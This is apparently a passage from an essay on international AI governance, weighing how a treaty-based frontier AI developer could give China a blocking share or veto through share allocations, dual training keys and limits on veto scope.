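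The governments' willingness to negotiate could depend on which of these figures they believe. American officials who look at the data-centre figures may conclude that the United States will win anyway and need not share, while Chinese officials who look at the model figures may think China can still catch up. China would then resemble the capable laggard that Stafford and colleagues worry about, which has too good a chance of winning to give up but is too far behind to be patient.

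### A veto for China

Dividends and cheap access would probably satisfy most governments, but neither would reduce what China gives up by closing its programme while the United States controls the only lawful one, so China would need a share of the power. Forethought encourages China to join and buy shares, but China would not be a founder. Even if it bought all the shares on offer, which are 23% of the total, it could not block a major decision that the United States and the other founders supported, because they would hold 67%.

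To block a two-thirds vote, China would need more than a third of the shares.

| | Forethought's plan, if China buys all it can | With a blocking share for China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 41% |
| Other eight founders | 15% | 15% |
| States in good standing | 10% | 10% |
| China | 23% | 34% |

The United States would lose its majority, and there would be nothing left for India, Brazil or France to buy. The treaty could instead leave the shares unchanged and require both countries' consent for major decisions. The Americans would then still control budgets and prices, but their majority would be of little use in the most important decisions, such as whether to deploy a new model.

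Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a technical version, in which no large training run could start without a key from each major power. They think the United States and China would be more willing to give each other such a key for a third party's computers than for their own. The developer could also put its data centres where either country could destroy them with conventional weapons. This safeguard is crude, but it would work even if someone bypassed the keys.

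Giving Beijing and Washington a veto each could easily paralyse the developer. If they disagreed about a model, nobody would get it. That may be acceptable for a training run, where delaying wrongly is usually safer than proceeding wrongly, but it would be a poor way to decide on a vaccine or an urgent software patch. The treaty could therefore limit the vetoes to training new models, deploying them and releasing weights, and leave dividends and finished products to ordinary votes. Otherwise, either country could hold up everyone else's benefits to win an unrelated dispute.

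The American government might reject even this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that the United States would consult its allies in a joint project but give them no formal say. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and after the war the Americans denied them access to the bomb. A government that treats its closest allies this way is unlikely to give China a veto unless it is very frightened of the technology or no longer sure of its lead.

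An allied project without China might still make China feel somewhat safer than a purely American one, because a surprise attack would be harder to plan in secret with so many governments involved. But that would give China little reason to close its own laboratories. China and the United States could more easily agree to limit their programmes than to close them, because each could still respond if the other cheated. That would slow the race but leave two developers instead of one, and other countries would have to bargain with both for a share of the benefits.
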